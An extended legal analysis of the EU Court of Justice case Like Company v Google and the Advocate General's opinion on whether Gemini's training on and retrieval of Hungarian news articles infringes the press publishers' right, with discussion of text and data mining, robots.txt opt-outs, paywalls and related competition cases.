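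The written reference is less clearly limited to Gemini, because Like Company also names Google Search as a platform that needs its consent, and the Hungarian court refers to editorial content that people can reach through search results. Even so, the claim does not fit AI Overviews or AI Mode well. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, the last month of the longer claim period, and AI Mode only in 2025. A judgment about fetching and summarising articles could still influence later disputes over both products, since they also compose answers from web pages.

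### The timetable

The Court had scheduled Szpunar's opinion for 3 September 2026, but he delivered it on 3 November. The Court's press release gives no reason for the delay. The opinion's length may be one reason. Rijo counts 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes, and Szpunar acknowledges that it is much longer than usual because he also addressed the questions he considers hypothetical.

The Court has not announced a date for the judgment. Its press release of 3 November states only that the judges are beginning their deliberations and will rule later. *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online policy tracker, lists the case as "under deliberation".

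A judgment in 2027 seems likely. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) predicted in July 2025 that the ruling would not come before 2027, and Courthouse News expected several months to pass between the opinion and the judgment. In the Meta case, the judges took ten months after Szpunar's opinion of July 2025. The same interval here would put the judgment in early September 2027. The Hungarian court would then still have to decide the lawsuit.

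## First alleged act: training Gemini on the articles

Like Company alleges that Google trained the models behind Gemini on its articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, Szpunar would leave this allegation aside because evidence is lacking and because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication. If the judges follow his advice, they will not rule on the other points he discusses about training and the TDM exception. National courts may still cite that discussion because the EU court has never decided the point.

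### What could prove that Google used the articles

Szpunar wrote in a heading of his opinion that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. This is a fair description of the evidence, because Like Company's only example is an answer about a named web page, which retrieval explains better than training does. But it seems too strong as an estimate of how likely Google was to have used the articles. Developers collect training data from the open web on a huge scale, and a free news site is the kind of source they use. Even Keller, who thought the dolphin answer had little to do with training, saw little doubt in his Wolters Kluwer post that Google had trained Bard's model on large amounts of protected material from the public internet.

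A publisher has few ways to find better evidence on its own. Its server logs show when Google's crawlers visited, but the same crawlers collect pages for Google Search, so the publisher can't tell from a visit what Google later did with the text. Some training sets are public, including C4, one of the best known, which Google built from an April 2019 web crawl. Anyone can search C4 for a domain, but the results are useless for a claim under Article 15 because the crawl predates the right's cut-off in June 2019.

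The publisher could also test the model by switching off web search, entering the opening lines of an article and checking whether the model continues in the original words. A long exact match would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the article, but a failure would prove little, because models rarely memorise a text that occurs only once or twice in their training data. Researchers have developed statistical tests that measure whether a text is unusually predictable to a model, but these are unreliable for large models. A formulaic news report, for example, can be predictable to a model that was never trained on it.

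The remaining source of evidence is Google's own records. Under the EU's directive on the enforcement of intellectual property rights (2004/48/EC), a court can order a party to produce specified evidence that it controls if the other side has already presented reasonably available evidence that is enough to support its claim. A publisher therefore needs some evidence of training before it can obtain Google's records this way.

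This difficulty is an argument for answering the Hungarian court's questions now. Before ordering Google to disclose its training data, the Hungarian judges might reasonably want to know whether training on the articles would infringe any right. But they could also establish the facts first and then consult the EU court again, which would give that court a real training process to assess.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 may make the evidence easier to obtain in future. Hannes Snellman, a Nordic law firm, explains that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect publishers' reservations and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar points to this summary when considering how rightholders can check whether a developer has respected their opt-out.

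The summary allows only a rough check of whether a site was scraped. Under the European Commission's template, large providers list the top tenth of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A local news site with thousands of articles could well appear on the list, since most domains contain little text. But the entry would not identify any article, and a site missing from the list could still have been scraped.

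Google may never publish a summary for the models in Like Company's claim. The duty to publish one began in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The claim covers the period up to May 2024, and Google has since replaced the models involved. A publisher suing over a newer model could use its summary to support a request for disclosure.

### Whether training is an "online use"

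Szpunar's other reason, which does not depend on evidence, is that Article 15 covers only online use, and nobody receives an article during training. In retrieval, by contrast, an online service obtains the article to answer a particular user.

The directive's exception for text and data mining expressly limits the rights in Article 15(1), which is a serious objection to the view that mining can never be an online use. The EU legislature would have had no reason to mention Article 15 there unless it thought that some mining would otherwise infringe those rights.

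This objection does not defeat Szpunar's reading. A media monitoring service, for example, may copy and analyse news articles to supply reports to its clients over the internet. That is mining within an online service, so the reference to Article 15 still has a purpose even if model training falls outside that article.

A publisher could also argue that Google copies the articles over the internet when it collects training data, and that this alone is online use. That argument works only if "online" describes how the company obtains an article rather than how it exploits it. The second reading seems more natural, because the legislature created the right in response to aggregators and monitoring services that reused news online, but the point is still open to dispute. The European Copyright Society noted that "online use" defines the scope of the right, and warned that an ambiguous account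 of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI.

Szpunar's argument about online use is also in some tension with his conclusion that question 2 is inadmissible. If the judges hold that training is not an online use, they will have decided that Article 15 does not apply to it, and so answered much of question 2.

The judges' choice between the two reasons therefore matters to other publishers. If they reject the questions only for lack of evidence, a publisher with better evidence could rely on Article 15 against training in a later case. If they adopt the argument about online use, publishers throughout the EU would instead need copyright, usually acquired from their journalists, because the author's reproduction right is not limited to online use. Like Company, which claims no copyright, would then lose on training even if Google handed over a complete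 list of its training data.

### Training outside the European Union

Copyright and related rights are territorial, so a Hungarian right protects only against acts in Hungary. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, infringement claims are governed by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. If Google trained the model in another member state, Like Company has relied on the wrong national law, although that state's law must also comply with the EU directives. If Google trained it in the United States, American law would normally govern the copying there.

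Szpunar takes up this problem before he examines the copies, asking whether EU law can protect against training "carried out outside the European Union". *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, recalls that he had already considered the territorial reach of copyright in his opinion in *Grand Production*, a case about the online retransmission of television broadcasts. He indicated there that a member state's copyright law might apply to content accessible from the EU even if the original broadcast was directed at a country outside it. The Court never decided that case because the national court withdrew its questions.

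That reasoning is hard to apply to training. The location of a retransmission's viewers gives the judges a reason to apply local law, but a training run has no audience. The same difficulty affects the targeting test, which The IPKat finds reflected in Article 15 and which depends on whether a company directs its activity at a particular country. Google directs the finished chatbot at Hungarian users, but it does not direct the copying on its training servers at anyone.

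One way around the problem would be to treat training and the chatbot's later answers as a single activity. In a March 2026 TechnoLlama post, Andres Guadamuz called a line of questioning from Szpunar at the hearing "particularly problematic" because, in his view, it merged the two. His objection is sound as a matter of territorial law. If an answer shown in Budapest made the earlier training part of the same act, Hungarian law could govern copying in an American data centre, and a developer would in effect have to comply with the strictest copyright law in any country where it offered its chatbot. The written opinion at least covers training in a part headed "hypothetical", separately from the chatbot's use of articles.

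The AI Act partly addresses Like Company's concern that companies could avoid European rules by moving their servers. According to recital 106, a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the Act's copyright obligations wherever it trained the model. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) treats the question of which law applies to text and data mining separately from whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe.

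Breaking the AI Act and infringing copyright have different consequences. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy that respects rightsholders' reservations, and the European Commission enforces that duty. The Act does not make a copy made in the United States count as one made in Hungary, or give a Hungarian publisher a claim for infringement.

### The copies made before and during training

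Training on protected texts involves reproducing them, Szpunar concludes. He distinguishes the stages before training, training itself and the finished model.

The earliest copies are the easiest to identify. A crawler downloads a web page, and the developer stores it, usually with many millions of others. Software then removes menus and advertisements, discards duplicates and filters out unwanted material, often saving a new version of the text at each stage. It also converts the words into numbered tokens. The software can convert these numbers back into the original words, so the tokenised file is still a copy of the article.

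During training, the computer loads portions of this material into its processors' memory, and it may load the same text more than once. The text must be in memory for the computer to detect patterns in it, even if detecting patterns is not itself reproduction, as the Commission argues. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers temporary copies, so Szpunar's conclusion fits its wording better. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a legal analysis of the Like Company reference, also argues that training may involve acts of reproduction under Article 2.

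The exemption for temporary copies would not cover all of this copying. It might cover some of the copies held briefly in a processor's memory, but a developer may keep its collection of texts for years and train several models on it. Such a collection is neither transient nor incidental, so the developer needs permission or an exception that allows longer storage, such as the one for text and data mining.

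### Whether the model itself contains a copy

Whether the finished model contains copies of its training data has larger consequences. If it does, deleting the training data would not remove those copies, and a company that installed the model on a server in the EU would make new ones there, wherever it had trained the model. A ruling that models contain copies could therefore avoid much of the territorial problem.

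Verfassungsblog (2025), an academic blog on public law, discusses memorisation and whether the model itself is a copy. The argument that it is starts from the breadth of Article 2. A compressed file contains no readable sentences, yet it is a copy because software can restore them. If a short prompt reliably makes a model output an article, the weights serve much the same purpose as the compressed file. Whether the developer intended to store the text should not matter. The IPKat cites an Advocate General's remark in another case that incidental copies are still copies, and describes it as useful for the "possibly inflated" debate about memorisation.

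The opposing argument is that, for most texts, the weights contain no passage that the developer could locate or extract. Calling the whole model a copy of every article in its training data would therefore stretch the meaning of reproduction a long way.

Two courts reached different results on this point in November 2025, though on quite different facts:

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
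|---|---|---|
| Court | Munich Regional Court I | High Court of England and Wales |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which generate text | Stable Diffusion, which generates images |
| Material | Lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs |
| Finding on the model | It contained copies of the lyrics | It did not store copies of the photographs |

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that simple prompts made OpenAI's chatbot reproduce the lyrics largely word for word. The Munich court compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this counted as a reproduction under Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive. The court accepted that the TDM exception could cover copies made to assemble the training data, but refused to extend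 it to memorised lyrics, reasoning that the model had retained the works themselves and not just information about them.

The English dispute was narrower because Getty, a picture agency, abandoned its claim about training during the trial. It lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible object could be such a copy but rejected the claim, because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

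The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model in their case could reproduce particular works, whereas the English judge found that the model before the English court stored none. A sensible rule would assess each work separately and treat a model as containing a copy only of texts it can reproduce. The English court was also applying a different law, a British statute on imported infringing copies, and new judgments of the EU court no longer bind the UK.

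Both decisions come from courts of first instance. The Munich judgment was not final when delivered, and in December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. Neither decision binds the Court of Justice, although the Munich ruling is more relevant to it because it applies the same directives.

Even the Munich approach offers Like Company little help. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, which makes memorisation more likely, whereas the dolphin article was a minor local report. Like Company has not shown that any Gemini model can reproduce the article without web access. The invented pool in Gemini's answer also suggests that the model had not memorised it.

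### Whether text and data mining covers training

Szpunar bases his conclusion on the wording, context and purpose of the exception. The wording supports him, because the definition he quotes covers "any automated analytical technique" and gives patterns, trends and correlations only as examples. Training fits this definition fairly well, because the software analyses a large body of text to determine which words tend to follow others.

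The AI Act is part of the context. Its duty to respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive would make little sense if training could never be text and data mining. As for purpose, the EU legislature wanted Article 4 to give private companies legal certainty, and it mentioned developing new applications and technologies as one use of mining.

Several scholars nevertheless argue that the exception was not written for generative AI. In a 2024 study commissioned by the German authors' organisation Initiative Urheberrecht, the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argued that mining extracts information from works, while generative training also exploits the way they are expressed. Nicola Lucchi's 2025 study for the European Parliament also concluded that the legislature had not designed the exception for this technology. On this view, an exception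 for finding facts and trends in texts should not allow a company to build a system that generates competing texts.

The historical argument is strong because the EU adopted the directive in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when few people expected language models to replace visits to news sites. The AI Act came five years later and regulates what providers must do, so it is only indirect evidence of what the earlier legislature meant. But laws often apply to technologies that legislators did not foresee, and the definition refers to "any" technique, which makes it hard to exclude one merely because it is new. The distinction between information and expression is more persuasive for passages a model can reproduce, and the Munich court refused to apply the exception to such passages.

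A German appeal court has since applied the concept of mining to an earlier stage of AI development. According to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled on 10 December 2025 against Robert Kneschke, a photographer who had sued the non-profit LAION. LAION had downloaded images to compare them with their descriptions. The court held that this was reproduction for text and data mining because the automated comparison produced information about correlations. The ruling supports Szpunar on preparing training data, but LAION was not training a chatbot, and the court accepted that LAION could rely on the separate exception for scientific research.

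Like Company has argued that Google falls outside the exception because it did not conduct legitimate scientific research and caused economic harm, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. In its argument about research, Like Company confuses Article 4, which is open to companies, with the separate research exception in Article 3. Its economic argument is better but falls under the three-step test.

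### Lawful access and the right to opt out

Even under Szpunar's view, developers need lawful access to the works they train on. Cornelißen reports that this condition rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers), and bars developers from circumventing technical protection measures. Balatonkornyeke.hu is free to read, so Google would probably have met the condition for the dolphin article unless the site had blocked its crawlers.

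The other condition concerns the publisher's reservation, or opt-out. Cornelißen writes that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common machine-readable method and expressly includes Google-Extended. Szpunar even thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use could suffice, provided current crawlers can reliably understand it. In his view, uniform standards would be ideal and are on the way.

On his view of terms of use, whether an opt-out is valid depends on the technology available at the time. A modern language model can easily interpret a sentence such as "we do not permit AI training", but crawlers could not reliably act on it a few years ago. In Kneschke's case, the Hamburg court was not satisfied that software in 2021 could have processed an opt-out that a picture agency had written in ordinary language. The same sentence on a publisher's site might therefore be an effective opt-out against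 a crawler in 2026 but not against one in 2021.

The wording of a reservation can also make it ineffective. Hannes Snellman describes another judgment as requiring opt-outs to identify their targets explicitly, so implied or generic reservations are insufficient. This is demanding for a small publisher, because new crawlers appear regularly and the publisher may not know their names until they have visited. A shared signal would help, and Cornelißen says that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect one in robots.txt against AI training, though it does not cover retrieval.

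Google introduced Google-Extended in late September 2023, after the dolphin article had appeared and more than three months into the period covered by Like Company's claim. Before then, a publisher could not use that setting to refuse training while remaining in Google Search. The publisher could have stated a reservation in its terms of use or metadata, but it is doubtful that Google's crawlers would have recognised it. An opt-out added later could keep an article out of future training sets, but it would not remove the article's influence from a model Google had already trained.

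Google welcomed this part of the opinion. A spokesperson told AFP's *IA* (2026) that Szpunar recognises that EU law permits training on publicly accessible information, and pointed to controls that let publishers object to the use of their content. Google's argument depends on these controls, because public access alone does not permit training once a publisher has opted out.

### The three-step test and the market for licences

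An exception that covers an activity in principle must also pass the three-step test, which the CDSM Directive takes from the InfoSoc Directive and which comes from international copyright treaties. The exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Szpunar considers that training meets all three requirements.

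The special-case requirement is meant to prevent exceptions so broad that they undermine the right. "Special" here generally means that an exception has a defined scope, and Article 4 has one. Critics can object that a commercial AI industry copying much of the public web is hardly special, but the number of companies that use the exception does not in itself make its purpose undefined.

Normal exploitation is harder to assess because publishers have begun to sell training licences. Schrepel notes that Szpunar acknowledges in the opinion that a market for such licences already exists (point 122) and that free training would reduce licensing revenue (point 135). If selling these licences is a normal way to exploit an article, an exception that makes them unnecessary seems to conflict with normal exploitation.

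Developers have a reason to pay for training licences only if the law might require them, so it is circular to argue that the law should protect the licensing market because that market exists. The opt-out partly solves this, because a publisher that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights and negotiate. But this works only if developers respect the reservation, and it does little for publishers whose articles were collected before they knew how to object.

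Lost revenue also matters to the last requirement, but only "unreasonable" prejudice is prohibited. According to Schrepel, Szpunar observes at point 130 that copyright does not protect against competition as such. A news site that loses readers to a better-written rival has no copyright claim, and under Szpunar's principle neither would one that loses readers to a chatbot, so long as the chatbot does not take protected expression. American judges have been less consistent on this. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if its output copied none of their sentences.

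Szpunar notes that negotiating individual licences with every rightholder would involve considerable transaction costs (point 137), and that a tariff may be preferable where such costs are high (point 151). A tariff is a standard price that a collecting society could charge developers, distributing the proceeds among rightholders. This somewhat complicates his case for free training, because publishers could be paid without millions of separate contracts. A compulsory tariff covering press publishers' right would probably need EU legislation, because the *Meta* judgment protects their power to refuse.

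Schrepel mainly criticises Szpunar for supporting few of his economic statements with evidence. Schrepel counts 34 premises about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and finds no measurement of licence prices behind the others. He accepts that several of the unsourced statements, including those about competition and tariffs, are standard economics. The lack of figures still weakens the discussion of unreasonable prejudice, because the harm to publishers could be trivial or severe depending on what developers would have paid for their articles.

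## Second alleged act: fetching articles from the publisher's website

Like Company has better evidence of retrieval than of training, since the dolphin prompt named its website. In his introduction, Szpunar says press publishers complain that AI companies scrape their articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries can replace the articles. His analysis helps publishers less with the scraping than with the summaries. If a news site is open to everyone and does not block bots, Google can generally fetch its articles for Gemini without infringing the press publishers' right, unless the answer repeats an article too closely.

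### Why fetching an article is an online use

Szpunar considers retrieval, unlike training, to be an online use of a press publication. Retrieval and training can involve the same article and even the same crawler, but in retrieval an online service consults particular articles to answer one person's question, much as a media monitoring service does for its clients.

Article 15 gives publishers both a reproduction right and a right of making available. The reproduction right would add little if it covered only copies that the public can see. This counts against a possible objection from Google that fetching, like training, is internal processing because users never see the fetched text.

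The distinction is less clear for companies that collect news in advance. Suppose a company downloads the day's articles every night into a database for its chatbot to search the next morning. The company makes the copies before any user asks a question, but the chatbot later retrieves the articles themselves, so this looks like online use. If the company instead trained its model on the same articles every night, Szpunar's reasoning would put the copying outside Article 15, although users might notice little difference.

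In his opinion on the Belgian law, he treats a service's reuse of an article already online as an act separate from the publisher's posting of it, which supports his view of retrieval.

Szpunar also finds that the use in the Hungarian case is not "manifestly free" under Article 15. Google can argue against this by relying on the exclusion of very short extracts, and Bonadio and Guadamuz conclude that retrieval-based summaries fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase content within that limit. However, their conclusion concerns the text of the answer, and a system may first copy all 579 words of the article to write two sentences about the dolphins. That copy is longer than a very short extract.

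### Why EU law applies

Territoriality is less of a problem here than for the training claim. Szpunar considers that Article 15 may regulate retrieval "in accordance with the principle of territoriality", and the facts support this. Google Ireland offers Gemini to people in Hungary, and the user wanted a summary in Hungarian of an article on a Hungarian site.

The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Football Dataco* (2012), where a company sent live football statistics from servers abroad to internet users in the United Kingdom. It held that the use took place at least in the country whose public the company targeted. That case concerned the EU's special right in databases and the sending of data to users, so it more directly supports applying Hungarian law to the chatbot's answer than to a copy in the memory of an American server.

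A court could close this gap by treating the fetch and the answer as one activity. The system fetches the article seconds before it answers, and only for the user who asked. Merging training with a chatbot's answers is hard to justify, because months may separate them and the training serves every user. If Hungarian law covered only the answer, a provider could avoid the rule against circumventing paywalls by fetching Hungarian articles through a data centre in Virginia.

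### The copies made to answer one question

Szpunar says only that retrieval "may involve" technical copies. The caution is sensible because the Hungarian court made no findings about how Google's system works. A typical system could make the following copies before or while it answers:

| Copy | Typical lifetime | Exemption for temporary copies |
|---|---|---|
| The page in the search index | Days or months, until the search engine revisits or drops the page | Unlikely to apply |
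| The text obtained for one question | Seconds, unless the system saves it for reuse | May apply |
| The passages in the model's input | Until the answer is complete, or while the conversation continues | May apply |
| A saved record of the conversation, if it includes the passages | Weeks or longer | Unlikely to apply |

Szpunar considers such copies "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. Google relies on the exemption for temporary copies and on the TDM exception, both of which limit the press publishers' right as well as copyright.

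The exemption for temporary copies fits the short-lived copies fairly well. In 2012 the Court of Justice applied it to Infopaq, a Danish company that scanned newspapers, converted the scans into text and searched them for clients' keywords to help its staff write summaries more efficiently. The Court accepted that such copies could serve a lawful use because EU law did not restrict writing summaries as such. It also required that the copies bring no profit beyond what the lawful use brings, and that the process not alter the article. Gemini's copies serve a similar purpose, although Infopaq's staff wrote the summaries and Gemini generates them.

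The exemption applies only if the sole purpose of the copy is a lawful use or a transmission. If Gemini reports the facts in new words, the use is lawful, but an answer that closely follows the article's form of expression may infringe. But the system makes the copy before anyone knows which kind of answer it will produce. Courts could judge the copy by what the service normally does with articles, and treat an occasional answer that is too close to the article as a separate infringement.

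Applying the TDM exception to retrieval is harder to justify. Software that analyses thousands of pages to find the three most relevant to a question is plausibly mining them. Writing a readable summary of those three is different, even though the summary is "information" in the ordinary sense. If every automated summary counted as text and data mining, the exception would cover much of what news aggregators do, and Article 15 would lose a good deal of its effect against them.

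The choice of exception matters because publishers can opt out of the TDM exception by making a valid reservation, but they cannot opt out of the exemption for temporary copies. Recital 9 of the CDSM Directive confirms that this exemption still applies to mining that stays within its limits. A chatbot provider that ignored a reservation might therefore infringe by keeping a database of articles, but not by holding the same articles in memory for a few seconds.

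Neither rule helps much if a company obtained an article unlawfully. The TDM exception requires lawful access. In 2017, the Court of Justice refused to apply the temporary copies exemption to films that people streamed from pirate sites through a media player sold for that purpose. Szpunar's first test is consistent with both rules.

### What counts as unlawful access

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the *Like Company* opinion, whether retrieval falls within the publisher's reproduction right depends on how closely the answer follows the article and whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully. Unlawful access includes, in particular, circumventing effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict access to the article or its extraction.

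The press release joins these factors with "and", but Rijo and Schrepel both read them as alternatives. Their reading is more sensible. If all the factors were required, a company could break through a paywall, copy the whole article and escape liability because its chatbot paraphrased the text well.

The reference to extraction matters for free news sites because a site can let people read its articles while blocking bots. For example, it can reject requests from known crawlers, limit how many pages a visitor can load per minute, or present a puzzle that is hard for software to solve. A crawler that disguises itself to get past such a block has circumvented it, even though any person could have read the page for free.

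In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. Cloudflare set up new websites closed to bots, asked Perplexity about them, and reported that it still gave detailed answers. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity used one disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the account. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity's conduct would be a fairly clear example of the circumvention Szpunar describes.

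Under the InfoSoc Directive, a measure is effective when the rightholder controls use of the material through an access control or protection process that achieves its objective. The measure need not be unbreakable, because one that nobody could circumvent would not need legal protection. A login that only subscribers can pass meets the definition. Many paywalls are weaker because the site sends the whole article to every visitor's browser and then uses a script to hide most of it. A program that ignores the script receives the full text without breaking anything. A court could still call such a paywall effective because it stops ordinary readers, but a provider would have a reasonable argument that it had circumvented nothing.

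A further difficulty is that publishers often let Google's search crawler through their paywalls so that subscriber articles appear in search results, and Google publishes instructions for doing so. If Gemini then used the stored text to compose an answer, Google would have obtained it with the publisher's permission, though for a different purpose. On a narrow view, there would be no unlawful access. But the press release's words "in particular" show that circumvention is only one example, so a court could also find that the permission was limited to search. For publishers that depend on subscriptions, the scope of that permission may matter more than how courts treat outright hacking.

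Google itself objects when others circumvent its blocks. It filed a lawsuit in the United States against SerpApi, which helps businesses extract data from Google's search results, accusing it of circumventing Google's technical protections. Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* (2025) objected that Google had built its own business on scraping. A federal judge in California has since dismissed Google's complaint, ruling that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose content appeared in the results (Law360, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). Google may file the claim again (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*).

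The ruling has no legal force in Europe. Its reasoning would not be a problem for most news publishers anyway, because a publisher that blocks bots from its own articles normally holds rights in them, whereas Google was protecting pages full of other people's content.

### Whether a line in robots.txt is enough

A line in robots.txt is harder to classify because it does not block crawlers. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York, ruling on the publisher Ziff Davis's claim against OpenAI, compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign and held that it did not effectively control access under American law.

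EU case-law gives that view some support. *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021) concerned framing, in which one website displays material from another inside its own page. The Court of Justice held that rightholders who want to limit their consent to framing must use effective technological measures. It reasoned that individual users in particular would otherwise find it hard to tell whether the rightholder objected.

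That reason is much weaker against Google. Its crawlers routinely read robots.txt, and it designed the Google-Extended entry itself, so it can hardly claim that it would not know of the objection. When the operator is a large company with automated systems for reading the file, there are good practical reasons to treat an explicit line in it as enough. But the word "effective" suggests that the measure must itself do some of the restricting.

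The opinion is not clear on this point. In a passage that Schrepel quotes, Szpunar refers to robots.txt "or other measures designed to block those bots", which implies that he regards the file as a blocking measure. But the official example of an effective measure is a paywall. Szpunar's acceptance of robots.txt as an opt-out from training does not settle the matter, because such an opt-out only has to be readable by machines and does not have to block them.

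The unlawful-access test is particularly hard to apply to Google-Extended. The entry does not block Google's crawler, so if Google ignored it, the access would still have been lawful and the objection would be to the later use of the articles. A court might treat that use as unauthorised extraction, or find that the entry made the TDM exception unavailable to Google, but Google could reply that the copies it made for the answer were temporary.

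A publisher that wants to be certain of keeping a crawler out needs to block it on its server rather than rely on robots.txt alone. But blocking Google's crawler this way is also the measure most likely to remove the site from Google's search results.

### Whether an open website implies consent

Google argues that a publisher who leaves articles open on the web implicitly consents to their use in a chatbot's answers. The argument has some support in German case law. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an artist who had put pictures on an open website, without technically blocking search engines, had consented to Google showing thumbnails of them in its image search. Site owners usually welcome such previews because they bring visitors.

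In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), a case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, the Court of Justice held that authors can consent implicitly, but only if they have actually learned of the future use and how to prohibit it. Google opened Bard to EU users eight days before the dolphin article appeared and introduced Google-Extended two months after the article. Leaving a website open in July 2023 is therefore poor evidence that its owner had agreed to chatbot summaries.

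Szpunar rejects Google's argument at point 227, as Schrepel recounts it, because Google uses the same bots for search and for the chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. A publisher might therefore leave its site open because it needs readers from search, even if it does not want a chatbot to summarise its articles.

This is a better reply than Like Company's argument that nobody can infer consent where Google paid nothing, because publishers have let search engines use their content without payment for decades. They did so in exchange for traffic, and Szpunar himself says the web rested on that bargain (point 159). A chatbot breaks that bargain when it gives readers what they wanted without sending them to the publisher's site.

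Point 227 is less persuasive for the period after Google introduced Google-Extended, because a site could then, by Google's account, refuse Gemini and stay in search. A publisher who knew of that setting and chose not to use it would look more like one who had consented. But a small publisher may never have heard of it, and Google clarified only later that it covered grounding. Inferring consent from failure to use the setting would also turn a right to give permission into a duty to object. The EU legislature made that choice for text and data mining, but not for online uses of press publications in general.

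Rejecting implied consent gives publishers of free articles limited help, because under Szpunar's approach Google can usually fetch an open article anyway. The absence of consent matters when the answer repeats the article's form of expression, because Google cannot then defend the repetition by saying that the site had no paywall.

### Whether publishers can bargain with Google

Fetching from an open site is usually free, so a publisher that wants to sell access for retrieval must first be able to withhold it. Szpunar thinks publishers can do this, and at point 235 he writes that his interpretation leaves them "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press publications to answer questions about the news accurately. In his view, AI companies have a reason to pay because publishers can block scraping and sue over answers that are too close to their articles.

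Schrepel, a scholar of competition law and technology, argues that point 227 undermines this conclusion. Bargaining strength depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it can do without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search engine that sends it most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's articles if one refuses. Schrepel says this means Google can wait for a deal but the publisher cannot. He also criticises Szpunar for deciding what the right covers before describing the market that results, when competition economists would start with each side's outside option.

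Schrepel is clearly right about publishers of routine news. If ten sites report that the ferries have stopped, Google needs only one of them, and the facts are free to use. An exclusive gives a publisher more leverage, but often only until a competitor reports the same facts in its own words. Large suppliers have more leverage. In January 2025 the Associated Press agreed to supply Google with a current news feed for Gemini, so there is some demand for reliable and timely reporting, at least from a worldwide agency.

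Schrepel's argument is weaker on what publishers lose by refusing. It holds for a publisher that blocks Google's crawler completely, but if Google-Extended works as Google describes it, a publisher can refuse the Gemini chatbot and lose much less than he suggests. The setting does not cover AI Overviews, so his criticism fully applies there. It also does not affect his other point, that Google can do without almost any single publisher.

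Szpunar's confidence is also hard to reconcile with his warning in the Meta case that blocking online services might hurt publishers more than the services. One possible explanation is that a chatbot that promises current information cannot easily do without news, whereas a social network can. Meta removed news from Facebook in Canada in 2023 to avoid paying for it. Even if that explanation is right, Google needs the press as a whole, while Like Company runs a few portals and would have to negotiate alone unless it joined other publishers.

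National law could correct some of this imbalance. In his opinion on the Belgian law, delivered three days after Schrepel published his criticism, Szpunar accepted that a member state may have an authority supervise the negotiations. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would also let states require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out a price, if publishers keep it confidential. Both sides must remain free to walk away. Italian law, at issue in the Meta case, goes further on search by forbidding services to make a publisher's content less visible in results while the parties negotiate.

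Such rules could help a publisher find out what its articles are worth to Google. They do not require payment for a use that Article 15 does not restrict, so a publisher without effective blocks on its site could still sell little except permission for answers that closely follow its wording.

### The competition cases

Competition law can address the link between search and chatbots more directly than the press publishers' right can. Schrepel lists the European Commission and the French, German, Spanish and UK authorities as having examined negotiations between publishers and Google since 2020, and objects that Szpunar cites none of them. The omission is understandable in an opinion about intellectual property, but less so at point 235, where Szpunar makes a claim about market power to show that his interpretation strikes a fair balance.

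In March 2024 the French authority fined Google 250 million euros for breaking commitments about negotiating with publishers. Google had trained Bard's underlying model on press content without telling the publishers or the authority. The authority also found that, until at least 28 September 2023, Google had given publishers no technical way to opt out of Bard without affecting how their content appeared on its other services. That period includes the first eleven weeks of Bard's availability in the EU, and the day of the dolphin article. The decision concerned French publishers and gives Like Company no claim, but it is good evidence for point 227 and against the idea that leaving a site open in the summer of 2023 signalled consent.

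The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google had abused a dominant position. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search. Schrepel says the investigation concerns the same conduct as the Hungarian lawsuit, which is only partly true, because the lawsuit is about the separate Gemini chatbot. He still described it as an investigation in mid-November 2026. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing, and opening an investigation does not mean that it has found an infringement.

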